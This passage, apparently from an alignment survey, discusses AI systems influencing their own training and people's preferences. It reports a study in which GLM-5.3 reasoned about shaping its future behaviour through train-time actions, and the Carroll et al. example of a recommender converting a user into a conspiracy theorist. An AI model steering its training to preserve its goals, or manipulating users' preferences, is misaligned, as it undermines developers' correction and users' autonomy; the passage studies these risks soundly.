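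A model can also consider how its actions will affect its own training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally did this without prompting. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account. The model appeared to believe it was protecting goals its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could help a model preserve goals they didn't want.

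A learning process that passes the test for influence may still learn the wrong thing. A trivial prior over rewards passes because it stays the same whatever the agent does. A rule that learns what the owner wants and assigns the opposite reward function also passes. The designer therefore has to justify the choice of η separately.

The agent may also change what people want, which is a deeper problem than changing what they say. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who can become a conspiracy theorist through a recommender system's influence. Bob at first values being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once he believes them, he values each showing at 100. A system that maximizes the sum of his evaluations, each made at the time, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Each evaluation accurately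 reports what Bob wants at that moment, so better inference would not remove the incentive to convert him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases. One of them, *natural shifts*, is close to the counterfactual remedy. It judges each step by the reward function that the person would have had at that time if the system had done nothing. This removes the reward for converting Bob, but also the reward for helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. It can still favour influence. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. The system pushes him into poetry anyway, because his unaltered preferences favour it. Each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many cases the system should do nothing.

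*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence instead of eliminating it. The designer caps how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and at each step. If the system models preferences as probabilities of choosing each action, it can measure a shift by the distance between the old and new probabilities. For the household robot, the caps might limit how much its cooking may change the owner's choices between dinner and clean clothes over a month. The designer must also choose a baseline for comparison. Doing nothing may suit a household robot, but the paper suggests a human tutor as the baseline for a teaching system, whose purpose is to change people.
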